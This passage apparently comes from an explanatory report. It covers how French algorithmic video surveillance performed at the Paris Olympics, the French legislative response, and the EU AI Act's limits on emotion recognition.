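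Alerts can also need much less interpretation when the system is used in the right place. The committee found intrusion alerts valuable on an uninhabited island near the Olympic rowing site at Vaires-sur-Marne, where no patrols were permanently stationed. Hardly anyone had a reason to be there, so a person's presence was worth checking whatever they intended. Branches, animals and insects still caused many false alerts, but the police could send a drone to look.

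The software was very bad at detecting people who had fallen. It had trouble telling a fall from someone lying down on purpose, and it also made cruder errors, such as mistaking the pavement in Cannes for a person on the ground. The Paris police dropped the task before the Games.

A low number of false alerts doesn't prove that a system works. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. Operators rarely checked what their systems had missed, so the French results are much more informative about false alerts than about undetected incidents. The police presence was also so heavy that the software could add little.

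### What the law restricts

These gaps left French legislators without a clear verdict. The Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it, though its users had unanimously welcomed it. Negotiators from both houses later agreed to extend the experiment through a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. A rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale noted that the extension would end in 2028, before those Games. In the summer of 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of a separate security law, RIPOST. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group critical of the law, puts algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main surveillance measures.

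Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason the Act gives is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added two paragraphs to the article on prohibited practices, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The emotion ban appears to be unchanged. In other settings, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. The special duties for this use will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the previous date as 2 August 2026.

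The Act does not treat detecting an obvious expression or gesture as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An employer's software may therefore report that a worker is frowning but not that the worker is angry. This is close to the distinction between thin and thick description, and the law allows only the thin one. The rule would not have prevented any of the errors in the table of cases, because none of those systems inferred an emotion. Unless the medical exception applies, it might rule out the tool that visually impaired employees described to Kuzminykh and Rintel, which would tell them whether colleagues in a meeting were bored or confused.
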